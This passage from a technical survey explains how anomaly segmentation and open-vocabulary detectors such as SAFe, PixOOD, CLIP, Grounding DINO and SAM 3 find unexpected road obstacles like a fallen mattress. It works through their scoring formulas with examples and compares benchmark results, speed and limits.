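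For every patch and class, PixOOD computes the distance to the nearest prototype and the output of a small classifier. It then compares how well the patch fits the class with how well that class's own training patches fit. If only 3% of road patches in the training data fit "road" as poorly as the new patch, the new patch's value for road is 0.03. The anomaly score is 1 minus the patch's highest value over all classes, so if 0.03 is the highest, the score is 0.97.

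### SAFe step by step

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, September 2026) also works with frozen features but estimates their probability density directly. It uses two versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. One is a transformer, which relates every part of the image to every other part. The other, ConvNeXt, combines neighbouring regions and preserves more local detail. SAFe takes features from the transformer's last layer and from two stages of ConvNeXt. For an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the two finer feature maps each have one list of numbers, z, for every square of 16 by 16 pixels, or 8,192 lists per map.

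For each of the three feature maps, SAFe trains a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a complicated cloud of points into a simple bell-shaped one. The flow takes the class y as a second input, and each class has its own bell curve. If u is the transformed version of z, then

log p(z|y) = log p(u|y) + the sum of the logs of the scale factors.

Here p(z|y) is the density of features z among training examples of class y, and p(u|y) is the height of that class's bell curve at u. The last term corrects for stretching by the flow. For example, if z were a single number and the flow doubled it, the points would spread over twice the width, so the density at z would be twice the height of the curve at u.

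Training adjusts the flows to make p(z|y) as high as possible for features from Cityscapes. At test time, SAFe doesn't know the class of a patch, so it adds up the densities for all known classes, each weighted by P(y), the class's share of the training data:

p(z) = Σ p(z|y) P(y)

This sum is the marginal likelihood, and a low value means that the features are rare under every known class. Suppose road makes up 50% of the training data, buildings 40% and cars 10%. A patch of asphalt with a density of 0.8 for road and nearly zero for the other two has a marginal likelihood of 0.4. A mattress patch with densities of 0.02 for road, 0.01 for building and 0.05 for car has a marginal likelihood of

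0.5 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.019,

about a twentieth of the value for asphalt. If SAFe had to choose a class for the mattress patch, "road" would still win with 0.010/0.019, or 53%. Only the marginal likelihood shows that none of the classes fits well.

The three flows each produce a map of values, on different scales. SAFe rescales each map using its median and the typical distance from that median, adds the three maps and reverses the sign, so that a high score means the pixel looks unfamiliar.

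SAFe scores each location independently, so the result can be patchy. To smooth it, SAFe uses SAM 3, a model that outlines regions from points or short phrases. SAFe gives SAM 3 a regular grid of points across the image, then averages the anomaly scores within each region SAM 3 outlines. If 30 locations on a mattress score 5 and another 10 score 1, the average is 4, and the whole mattress stands out. Where outlines overlap, SAFe blends their scores.

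Finally, SAFe uses SAM 3 to find the regions that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives them the lowest score in the image. In one example, this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. It could also hide a flat obstacle if the "road" region covers it. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, averaging and suppression together raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but FPR95 also rose, from 2.5% to 11.0%.

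Much of SAFe's accuracy comes from pretraining. In a smaller test with one flow and one network, replacing a ConvNeXt trained to classify labelled photographs with the DINOv3 version raised AP from 51.9% to 68.7%. SAFe isn't trained on pasted-in anomalies, but DINOv3's pretraining images almost certainly included objects such as cows and mattresses.

### What 0.04% means

SAFe's scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan leave little room for improvement. The table combines results from Chan, Lis and colleagues, Delić and colleagues and Mu and colleagues:

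| Method | Anomaly track: AP | Anomaly track: FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP | Obstacle track: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA | 94.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| SAFe | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

At the threshold where SAFe catches 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags 0.04% of ordinary road pixels (its FPR95), or about 400 in every million. A million scored pixels in the obstacle track include only about 3,100 obstacle pixels, and SAFe catches about 2,900 of them, so roughly seven in eight flagged pixels belong to an obstacle.

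The images in this track measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and about 39% of their pixels are road. SAFe wrongly flags about 320 pixels per image on average, roughly the area of an 18-by-18 square. The average doesn't show whether these pixels form a few large false alarms or many tiny ones, and a car would respond very differently to the two.

Separating individual objects is much harder. On OoDIS, SAFe had the best AP in the comparison for outlining each object, with 41.7% on the obstacle track and 17.7% on the anomaly track.

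### Why ISSU is harder

Delić and colleagues trained SAFe on Cityscapes and tested it on ISSU. For anomalies in the whole scene, its AP was 32.1% on the stills and 28.7% on the dashcam frames, and its FPR95 was 16.9% and 20.4%, respectively. ISSU's road-obstacle test uses the same images but counts only the road and the anomalies. On that test, SAFe's AP was 93.8% on the stills and 85.8% on the dashcam frames.

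SAFe therefore separates anomalies from the road surface quite well, even in a country it wasn't trained on, but it does worse on the rest of the scene. Laskar and colleagues describe Indian streets crowded with vehicles, pedestrians and roadside shops. Much of this belongs to the known classes but looks different from the European streets in Cityscapes. Training SAFe on ISSU's own images raised whole-scene AP to 58.8% on the stills and 54.2% on the dashcam frames, so the change of country explains part of the drop.

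Anomalies are also rarer in ISSU, filling 2.2% of the pixels in its stills compared with 13.8% in SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. This difference alone lowers precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. At a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4.1%, precision would be about 80% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track and about 36% on the ISSU stills.

After training on Cityscapes, some methods had a higher AP than SAFe on the stills, including RbA at 56.4% and UNO, another mask-based method, at 55.5%. But their FPR95 was 80.7% and 92.9%, against SAFe's 16.9%. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNO caught 79% of the anomalous pixels. Laskar and colleagues found that it missed some of the remaining objects so completely that catching them meant lowering the threshold until most of the image was flagged. Because a car must not miss whole objects, SAFe's lower FPR95 probably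 matters more than its lower AP. Even so, SAFe would flag about a sixth of the ordinary pixels at that threshold, which is too many to act on.

Laskar and colleagues also tested how light, camera quality and object size affected older methods trained on ISSU's own images:

- In low light, a category that includes rain and fog, RbA's FPR95 on the stills rose from 3.4% to 74.4%, even with outlier exposure.
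- RbA's AP fell from 79.1% on the stills to 37.7% on the dashcam frames, which came from a cheaper camera.
- On objects smaller than about 16 by 16 pixels, RbA had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall over whole regions, of 11.9%. For large objects it was 71.4%.

A mattress far down a motorway starts out in the smallest group.

De Martino and colleagues found an even steeper drop when scoring extended beyond the road. On LostAndFound, a small version of PixOOD had an AP of 87.5% when they scored only the road region, but 0.2% when they scored the full image. The labels may account for some of this. Chan, Lis and colleagues say that LostAndFound marks only the obstacles and the road surface, so flagging an unfamiliar object on the pavement would count as a false alarm. ISSU avoids this problem by not scoring unfamiliar objects more than two metres from the road. Even so, after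 training on Cityscapes, PixOOD's AP on the ISSU stills was 92.3% for road obstacles but 11.4% for anomalies in the whole scene.

A developer could make the car ignore everything outside the road, as the obstacle tests do. The car would then also ignore a deer on the verge, and if it misjudged where the road ends, it could miss an obstacle on the road.

### Using language to reduce false alarms

He and colleagues try to reduce false alarms in the background with VL-Anomaly, which adds CLIP's knowledge of how words relate to images. During training, VL-Anomaly pulls the segmentation model's features towards CLIP's representation of the correct class name, so that an oddly coloured tree still ends up close to "vegetation". For each pixel, it then combines three scores for every known class:

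anomaly score = 1 − the highest value of (0.7 × confidence + 0.2 × text similarity + 0.1 × image similarity)

Confidence comes from the segmentation model. Text similarity compares the class name with the features at that pixel, while image similarity compares it with the whole picture and so is the same for every pixel. Suppose the model is 50% confident that a patch is vegetation, but both similarities are 0.9. If no other class fits better, the anomaly score falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

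On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, VL-Anomaly had an AP of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 3.5%, compared with 88.7% and 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based method without language. On the obstacle track, which excludes sky and trees, Mask2Anomaly was slightly better, with an AP of 93.3% against 91.0%. This is consistent with language mainly helping with the background. VL-Anomaly also uses outlier exposure with COCO objects, so it doesn't rely on language alone.

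Yan and Elger use CLIP as a final check, without training the segmentation model any further. Their method looks for gaps in the area that Mask2Former recognises as road, crops the image around each gap and uses CLIP to compare the crop with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If one class gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the object as familiar. Otherwise, it marks the object as an anomaly.

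If CLIP is given only known classes, it could still assign a mattress a high probability for one of them. As an option, Yan and Elger add descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", which give the mattress another possible match.

### Speed

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one image on a workstation graphics card. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 214 metres in that time. The steps involving SAM 3 account for 75% of the delay, but without them the car would still travel more than 50 metres before SAFe finished.

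De Martino and colleagues showed in July 2026 that density-based methods can run much faster. The original PixOOD code processed only about four images per second on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for vehicles and robots, even with a small DINOv2 network and images reduced to 640 pixels across. It ran the final scoring step on the CPU, one class at a time. The team moved this step to the graphics processor, replaced much of the calculation with a precomputed table and compiled the whole program for the hardware. The new version processed 182 images per second on a desktop graphics card and 75 on the Orin. At the Orin's rate, a car driving at 100 km/h travels about 37 centimetres between results.

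PixOOD's best accuracy was not achieved at these speeds. Its AP of 87.5% on LostAndFound was measured on images 2,048 pixels wide. When those images are reduced to 640 pixels, an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to about six, less than half the width of one DINOv2 patch. On a railway test at this size, the fast version had an AP of 39.5% and an FPR95 of 37.4%. The work shows that the calculation can run in a vehicle, but not yet that it can reliably find small obstacles at that speed.

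### Using several frames

Most of these methods score each video frame separately, so an obstacle can appear in one frame's anomaly map and vanish from the next. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, measure this flicker with a score called video consistency. They take the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a short clip and calculate the share that the method also flags in every frame. If 1,000 pixels stay on the obstacle throughout the clip and the method flags 600 of them in every frame, consistency is 0.6.

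A method could get a perfect score by flagging the whole image. Rai and colleagues therefore calculate the same measure for the background, b, and combine it with the obstacle score, a:

2ab / (a + b)

If a method flags everything, b is zero and so is the combined score.

They also adapted SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, to score anomalies from consecutive frames. On LostAndFound, this version had an FPR95 of 6.2%, compared with 94.4% for RbA, a single-frame method. Its combined consistency was 54.2%, while RbA's was 36.5%. But a simple single-frame method that uses only the highest raw class score reached a consistency of 52.1%. The SAM 2 version was also poor at marking whole obstacles, with a region F1 score of 14.7%, compared with 46.7% for the best single-frame method.

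On SOS, another set of road-obstacle videos, RbA's AP was 86.2%, compared with 57.2% for a video version of Mask2Former. Rai and colleagues trained their video models on only two consecutive frames at a time, so these tests give little evidence of how much using more frames could help.

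## How text prompts let a detector name new categories

An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text at test time instead of relying on a fixed list, so it can name a mattress that anomaly segmentation would only flag. A developer can make the detector look for mattresses by typing "mattress", without labelling new images or retraining the model.

### Comparing images with words

Most of these detectors build on the idea behind CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million captioned images from the web and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, f, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, t. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their captions, which can form about a billion image-caption pairs, only 32,768 of them correct. Training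 raises the similarity of f and t for the correct pairs and lowers it for the others, which is why researchers call it contrastive.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(f, t) = (f · t) / (|f| |t|)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify an image, CLIP computes a text list tᵢ for each class name and applies softmax to the similarities:

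P(class i) = e^(s · cos(f, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(s · cos(f, tⱼ))

The scale s is a number learned in training, with an upper limit of 100. Suppose a region of a camera image shows a mattress standing on its edge, and the developer has supplied three class names. With made-up similarities and s = 100, the results might be:

| Class name | Cosine similarity | Similarity × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
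| Mattress | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| Truck | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| Pedestrian | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

The similarities are close together, but the scale turns a lead of 0.03 into a probability of 95%.

CLIP's best version correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. It did poorly on some tasks that matter for driving, such as recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Class names can also be ambiguous. "Crane" is both a machine and a bird, and ImageNet has a class for each.

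### From whole images to boxes

CLIP compares a text with a whole image, while a detector has to compare it with many regions and draw a box around each match. Some detectors compute a list of numbers for each candidate box and compare it with the class names at the end, but *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the text much earlier.

The developer joins all the class names into one prompt of up to 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Separate networks turn the image and the prompt into features, and six further layers let each set of features draw on the other. A mask prevents unrelated class names from influencing one another. Grounding DINO then compares the features xᵢ at each of more than 10,000 image positions with the features tⱼ of each token, and gives the position the score

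maxⱼ (xᵢ · tⱼ).

The 900 highest-scoring positions become the starting points for 900 queries, which several more layers refine using both the image and the text. The dot products of a query with the text tokens determine the class name of its box.

The prompt therefore affects which parts of the image Grounding DINO considers as well as how it labels the objects it detects. If the prompt lists only vehicles and people, the positions on a mattress could in principle fall outside the top 900, though a cutoff that high makes this less likely.

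Grounding DINO reached an average precision (AP) of 52.5% on COCO without training on COCO images, which Liu and colleagues call a zero-shot result. But the model had trained on other detection datasets that label many of the same categories, so the result is weak evidence about categories that had no labels in training.

### SAM 3 and its presence head

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. A user can also draw a box around an example. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) describes a detector with 200 queries, each of which estimates whether its object matches the phrase. Unlike in CLIP's softmax, a higher score for one class doesn't lower the scores of the others.

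Deciding whether there is a mattress in the picture at all can depend on the whole scene, whereas placing its outline depends on local detail. SAM 3 separates the two tasks with a presence head, a small extra component that makes one estimate for the whole image:

p(query matches phrase) = p(query matches phrase | phrase appears in image) × p(phrase appears in image)

Suppose the prompt is "mattress" and the road is empty except for a pale concrete block. The best query might score 0.9, because the block is the most mattress-like thing in view. If the presence head gives the image a probability of 0.05, multiplying the two gives a final score of 0.045. During training, the queries learn from a phrase only when the image contains a match, so the presence head has to handle images without one.

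SAM 3's main training set has 5.2 million images with 4 million different noun phrases and 52 million outlines. An AI model proposed phrases for each image, and an early version of SAM 3 outlined the matches. Human annotators, and later fine-tuned language models, checked whether the outlines were good and complete, and people corrected the failures. The set also includes hard negatives, which are phrases that don't apply to the image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 drew an outline anyway.

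With so many phrases, few everyday objects can be wholly new to SAM 3.

### SAM 3 compared with people

Carion and colleagues built their own benchmark, SA-Co, which has 207,000 phrases. In SA-Co/Gold, a subset of the benchmark, three people annotated every combination of image and phrase, so human performance could be scored too. The overall score is a recognition score multiplied by a localisation score. Recognition runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the model detects whether a phrase applies to an image. Localisation is an F1 score for the outlines on images where the phrase applies. Only outlines with a confidence above 0.5 count.

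| SA-Co/Gold | SAM 3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, outlines | 54.1 | 72.8 |
| Overall, boxes | 55.7 | 74.0 |
| Crowded scenes, outlines | 60.3 | 70.4 |
| Sports equipment, outlines | 63.0 | 80.4 |
| "Wiki-Common" concepts, outlines | 42.9 | 71.6 |

SAM 3 reached about 74% of the human score on outlines and 75% on boxes. Carion and colleagues put the figure at 75–80% on the project's web page. OWLv2, the best earlier model in the comparison, scored 24.6 on outlines. SAM 3 scored lower than people on both recognition (0.82 against 0.94) and localisation (65.9 against 77.0).

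In shorter training runs, the presence head raised recognition from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered localisation from 65.4 to 63.4, for a net gain of 1.5 points. Adding 30 hard negatives per image had a much larger effect, raising recognition from 0.44 to 0.68. A model apparently needs many negative examples to learn to recognise a category such as "mattress".

Carion and colleagues also report that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts outside its training data, such as aircraft types, and with unusual kinds of image, such as thermal pictures. Results on SA-Co don't establish how well such models recognise rare road and household objects.

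An outline in a camera image also doesn't show how far away the mattress is. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) combines outlines from text prompts with laser measurements to produce 3D boxes for road scenes, without extra training. The method's main weakness was imprecise 3D measurement rather than detection in the image. It also confused classes and had poorly calibrated confidence scores.

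### Someone has to supply the word

Zhang and colleagues point out in *NEST* that open-vocabulary detection suits targets that someone knows in advance. When a user tells a robot to fetch a bottle, the request supplies the text prompt. A car on a motorway gets no such prompt for an unexpected object, such as a mattress about to fall off a trailer.

If the developer in the CLIP example had left out "mattress", the same image region would have been labelled "truck" with a probability of 99.8%. Its similarity to "truck" would still be 0.24, but the probability would be divided only between "truck" and "pedestrian". Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that a finite list of prompts brings back the old assumption that every object belongs to a listed class.

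Researchers tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO images. They ran each detector on every image twice, once with all 80 class names as prompts and once without the names of the classes in that image, so every detection in the second run was a mistake. The detectors made between about 113,000 and 1.5 million mistakes, or roughly 20 to 300 per image. A confidence threshold would remove many of them. But at a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections from the first run, mistakes still outnumbered correct detections by at least three to one.

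All seven detectors are older than SAM 3, which scores each phrase separately and so doesn't have to assign every object to a listed class. If the prompts don't include "mattress", SAM 3 will probably return nothing for a mattress. In a self-driving car, missing the mattress may be worse than labeling it a truck, since the planner would at least brake for a truck.

### Generic prompts

A generic prompt such as "object" or "obstacle" fits every car and lamp post too, so the system would still have to work out which matches it already knows. SAM 3 may also have had little training on such vague words, because its annotators could reject phrases that were too ambiguous to outline.

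Developers can instead build a prompt that doesn't correspond to any word. *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) creates one for "none of the listed classes". It adds random noise to the text features of the listed classes, chooses a result that lies unusually far from them, and trains the detector to match unfamiliar regions to that result. Recall of unlisted objects improved by 4.77% to 8.70% over earlier methods, depending on the test.

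Miller and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding random strings such as "braxl" as decoys. An unlisted object counts as unknown if it resembles a decoy more than any real class name. With 100 decoys, the detector OV-DETR's mistakes fell from about 1.49 million to 239,000, but its mAP on the listed classes also fell, from 43.0% to 40.1%. Other detectors responded differently. With 100 random lists of numbers as decoys, Detic's correct detections dropped from 14,670 to 371.

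### Long vocabularies

A developer can also list thousands of names. This would cover much of the long tail of rare objects, since anyone listing road debris would think of mattresses, ladders and tyres. But each extra name is one more that the detector could wrongly match to an object. When Miller and colleagues added related nouns to the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, the image classifiers they tested became worse at both recognising the original classes and rejecting unlisted ones.

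Long lists of categories also take more computation. Grounding DINO accepts at most 256 tokens in a prompt, so a long list needs several passes. SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time. It can reuse its analysis of the image, but its detector has to process every phrase.

YOLOE, a fast detector from 2025, uses a learned prompt to find anything that looks like an object, then chooses the best match from 4,585 built-in names. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) tested it on 38 pictures of a robot's table, with 48 kinds of less common object, such as a carabiner and an audio amplifier. The larger version of YOLOE found and correctly named 14.2% of the objects, and it gave many wrong names with high confidence. Many of the built-in names don't refer to objects, because they come from a general image-tagging system.

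### Letting a model propose the names

A developer can also have a second model look at the image and suggest names, instead of preparing a list. Carion and colleagues built such a system, SAM 3 Agent, in which a VLM proposes noun phrases, passes them to SAM 3, checks the resulting outlines and tries new phrases until they match the request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the VLM, it scored 74.0 on the test set of ReasonSeg, a benchmark of requests that require reasoning, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier result. Each request describes what to look for, so the test shows that a VLM can turn an indirect description into the right noun. It doesn't show whether a VLM would name an object nobody had asked about, such as a mattress.

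Allgeuer and colleagues address that problem by finding the objects before naming them. Their system, AnomNOVIC, works in three steps:

- A network trained on 7,500 pictures of the robot's workspace without the test objects reconstructs each new picture as if the table were clear.
- Wherever the picture differs from the reconstruction, or a second output of the network marks something foreign, the system draws a box.
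- A classifier called NOVIC, which uses CLIP's image features, writes a noun for each box. Its training covered about 43,000 nouns.

AnomNOVIC correctly found and named up to 82.6% of objects from the 48 less common kinds, compared with 14.2% for YOLOE. However, AnomNOVIC had an advantage because it had learned what this particular table looked like and YOLOE had not.

A larger test, using 17 classes of more ordinary objects, measured finding objects separately from naming them. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AnomNOVIC's AP was 88.2% when the names didn't matter but at most 48.9% when they had to be right. Giving it the list of 17 classes raised the second figure to as much as 64.4%. AnomNOVIC had therefore found most of the objects it failed to name correctly, which is much safer for a robot than overlooking them.

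The method needs a workspace that stays largely the same. Allgeuer and colleagues also tried it with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, but they had again trained it on pictures of that interior. Developers of a driving system can't collect obstacle-free pictures of every road in advance. AnomNOVIC also takes about half a second per image, and a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

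### Checking a detector's labels with SAM 3

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, avoid having to name the unknown object. Their method, published in September 2026, uses SAM 3 to check the labels of an ordinary detector:

1. A detector with a fixed label list draws its boxes and gives each one a known class.
2. SAM 3 receives the name of every class that the detector has just reported. If the detector reported three cars and a cow, the prompts are "car" and "cow".
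3. The method compares each of the detector's boxes with SAM 3's boxes for the same class. If one overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.2 and has a high enough confidence, the method accepts the label. Otherwise it marks the object as unknown.

If the detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM 3 should find no cow there, and the method then treats the elephant as an unknown object. The same should happen with a mattress labelled "truck". The method needs no training, and nobody has to think of the word "elephant" or "mattress" in advance.

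Görnhardt and colleagues used a Deformable DETR detector trained on either the 20 classes of Pascal VOC or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. They set the confidence threshold so that the method accepted 95% of the boxes from images of known classes, then measured what share of boxed unknown objects it also accepted. This is again FPR95, but here a false positive is an unknown object accepted as known, so a high value means many missed unknowns. RONIN, the best earlier method that needs no training, uses an image generator to repaint each boxed region as the predicted class, then compares the result with the original.

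| Detector's known classes | Source of unknown objects | RONIN: unknowns accepted | SAM3-O2D2: unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | COCO | 25.4% | 6.6% |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| Pascal VOC | COCO, mixed images | 51.2% | 16.2% |

In the first four tests, known and unknown objects never share an image. The last test allows both in one image, as on a real road, and SAM3-O2D2 accepted about one in six unknown objects there. The high figure for OpenImages with Pascal VOC partly reflects labelling errors. In one image, for example, the detector correctly found a bottle, but the benchmark counted it as unknown.

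In the BDD100K tests, the unknown objects come from everyday photographs rather than road scenes, so they differ from the driving scenes in style as well as category. This may limit how well the results apply to cars, even though they look the most relevant.

SAM3-O2D2 took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, not counting the detector, while RONIN needed at least 0.48 seconds. Most of SAM 3's time goes into analysing the image, which happens only once, so increasing the number of prompts from one to three raised the time only from 36 to 53 milliseconds.

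The method is weaker on small and dark objects. With Pascal VOC and COCO, it wrongly accepted 3.7% of large unknown objects as known, but 21.7% of small ones. Its results also depend on how broadly SAM 3 applies a class name. When the detector labeled a pineapple a "potted plant", SAM 3 confirmed the label. In another image, SAM 3 rejected the label "chair" for an armchair, so the method marked a known object as unknown.

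An "unknown" mark doesn't always mean a new type of object. In images of known classes, the method wrongly rejected 5% of boxes, and nearly all of these were the detector's own errors, such as a wrong label or a box around nothing. Catching those errors is useful, but a planner would need to distinguish an object it should brake for from an empty box it should ignore.

The most serious gap in SAM3-O2D2 is that it can check only the boxes the detector has drawn. In 37% to 76% of the images of unknown objects, depending on the datasets, the detector reported nothing, so SAM 3 had no label to check. Görnhardt and colleagues mention that these images save computing time. On a road, such images would include one showing a mattress lying flat in the lane, which the detector has treated as background.

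## How well recognition holds up on rare and unseen categories

A text-prompted detector can be given the word "mattress" even if it hasn't learned what a mattress looks like. Its success in recognising one depends on its pretraining, and researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how well detectors recognise categories that are rare or missing in the pretraining data.

### Accuracy and pretraining frequency

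In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts of 4,029 concepts in five pretraining datasets with the performance of models trained on that data. They tested 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. When they grouped the concepts by frequency, the average zero-shot accuracy of the CLIP models rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of pretraining images that both show and name the concept, while a and b are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in n adds b percentage points to accuracy. If a model recognises concepts with 1,000 images 40% of the time and concepts with 10,000 images 50% of the time, it would need 100,000 images of a concept to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

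Models might recognize common concepts better because the pretraining data contains more near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a dataset of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and repeated the analysis on models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million generated images, where the mix of common and rare concepts differs from the web's. The second result makes it less likely that models do badly on rare concepts only because those concepts are difficult.

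More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the pretraining data, and largely the same ones were rare in each dataset. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. The gap therefore narrowed as models grew, so later models may do better than the 2024 result.

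### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Mattresses and motorways are each common in web pictures but rarely appear together. Two later papers examined how CLIP handles such combinations, and their findings differ somewhat.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reuses the 2024 counting method. It finds that how often each of two objects appears in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP recognises them together. This suggests that CLIP may do fairly well at recognising a mattress on a road, since mattresses and roads are both common.

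*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures instead how often two concepts appear together, compared with what chance would produce. The measure is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

If one caption in 1,000 mentions a mattress and one in 1,000 mentions a motorway, we would expect one in a million to mention both by chance. If only one in ten million does, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1, and the logarithm of that ratio, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), is negative. On generated images that pair an ImageNet object with a second object, CLIP's accuracy correlated strongly with PMI (r = 0.97) and differed by 14% between uncommon and common pairings. CLIP may therefore recognise a mattress less reliably on a motorway than in a bedroom, even though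 it has learned the object well.

### The case for zero-shot detection

Newer detectors do surprisingly well on categories with few labels. LVIS, a photo collection with more than 1,000 categories, has a separate group of rare ones. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports an average precision (AP) of 41.8% on that group for a detector that wasn't trained on LVIS. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) sets a harder task in which the system must generate the category names itself. When Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with downloadable weights, proposed names and SAM 3 located the objects, AP was 49.9% over all categories and 52.6% on the rare ones. An earlier system, VL-SAM, scored 25.3% and 23.4%.

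The rare categories did slightly better than the rest, but "rare" in LVIS means that few LVIS training images carry the label. Such a category can still appear in millions of web pictures. The test therefore gives little evidence about concepts that are rare in pretraining, and its results may not contradict the frequency result.

The LVIS scores also may not be fully zero-shot. *GroundAnything* (2026), which compares many models on LVIS, lists zero-shot status as "unknown" for the Qwen models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that proposed names in *VL-SAM-v3*. *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that one large version of Grounding DINO was pretrained on data that included COCO, so its COCO score isn't strictly zero-shot.

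The largest commercial models now also produce usable boxes from class names. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026, updated in November), GPT-6.1 Terra had a detection mAP of 84.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 84.5%, with a box counted as correct if its IoU with the labelled box was at least 0.5. Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports an mAP of 63.6% for GPT-6.1 Terra, averaged over stricter IoU thresholds.

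The classes include unusual ones, such as hot spots on solar panels. However, in four of the five sample tasks that Roboflow shows, the prompt has a single label and the image contains many matching objects. A model prompted only to find banana trees, for example, doesn't have to choose between labels. GPT-6.1 Terra also took about 14 seconds per image, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 400 metres.

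### Concepts chosen because they are rare

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built *Roboflow100-VL*, a benchmark of concepts that are uncommon in web pretraining data. They started with more than 500,000 public datasets on Roboflow's sharing platform, sorted them by popularity, and removed those with common classes or only one main object per picture. They spent 1,693 hours checking and correcting labels. The benchmark has 100 datasets, ranging from X-rays and aerial pictures to factory parts, with 164,149 images and 564 classes in total.

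Grounding DINO had a zero-shot mAP of 15.7% on Roboflow100-VL, compared with 49.2% on ODinW-13, an older collection from the same platform. It scored 2.1% on Roboflow100-VL's medical datasets. But detectors can learn Roboflow100-VL's classes from labelled examples. Grounding DINO reached 33.3% with ten examples per class, and small detectors trained on the full labels reached about 55%.

The low zero-shot scores on Roboflow100-VL reflect unhelpful class names as well as rare objects. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that a model can't solve from class names alone. Some names are acronyms, such as "DIP" and "MCP", and others depend on context, such as "block" in volleyball. A person who had never seen the datasets would also struggle with these names, but not with a clear one like "mattress".

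Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, tested newer models on a subset of 20 of these datasets. The table adds two results that Robicheaux and colleagues reported for the same subset:

| Model | Information about each class | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | Name and written instructions | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name | 15.5% |
| SAM 3 | Name | 16.3% |
| Grounding DINO | Name | 16.8% |
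| Gemini 3 Pro | Name | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with DetPO | Prompt improved using ten examples | 26.3% |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | Ten examples | 33.4% |
| Best entry in a 2025 competition | Ten examples | 50.1% |

Despite training on 4 million phrases, SAM 3 scored no better overall than Grounding DINO. It did much better on documents and sports but only about half as well on plants and animals (17.1% against 33.7%). The gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that general-purpose models are improving quickly. These scores date from March 2026, so they don't cover the Gemini 4 models.

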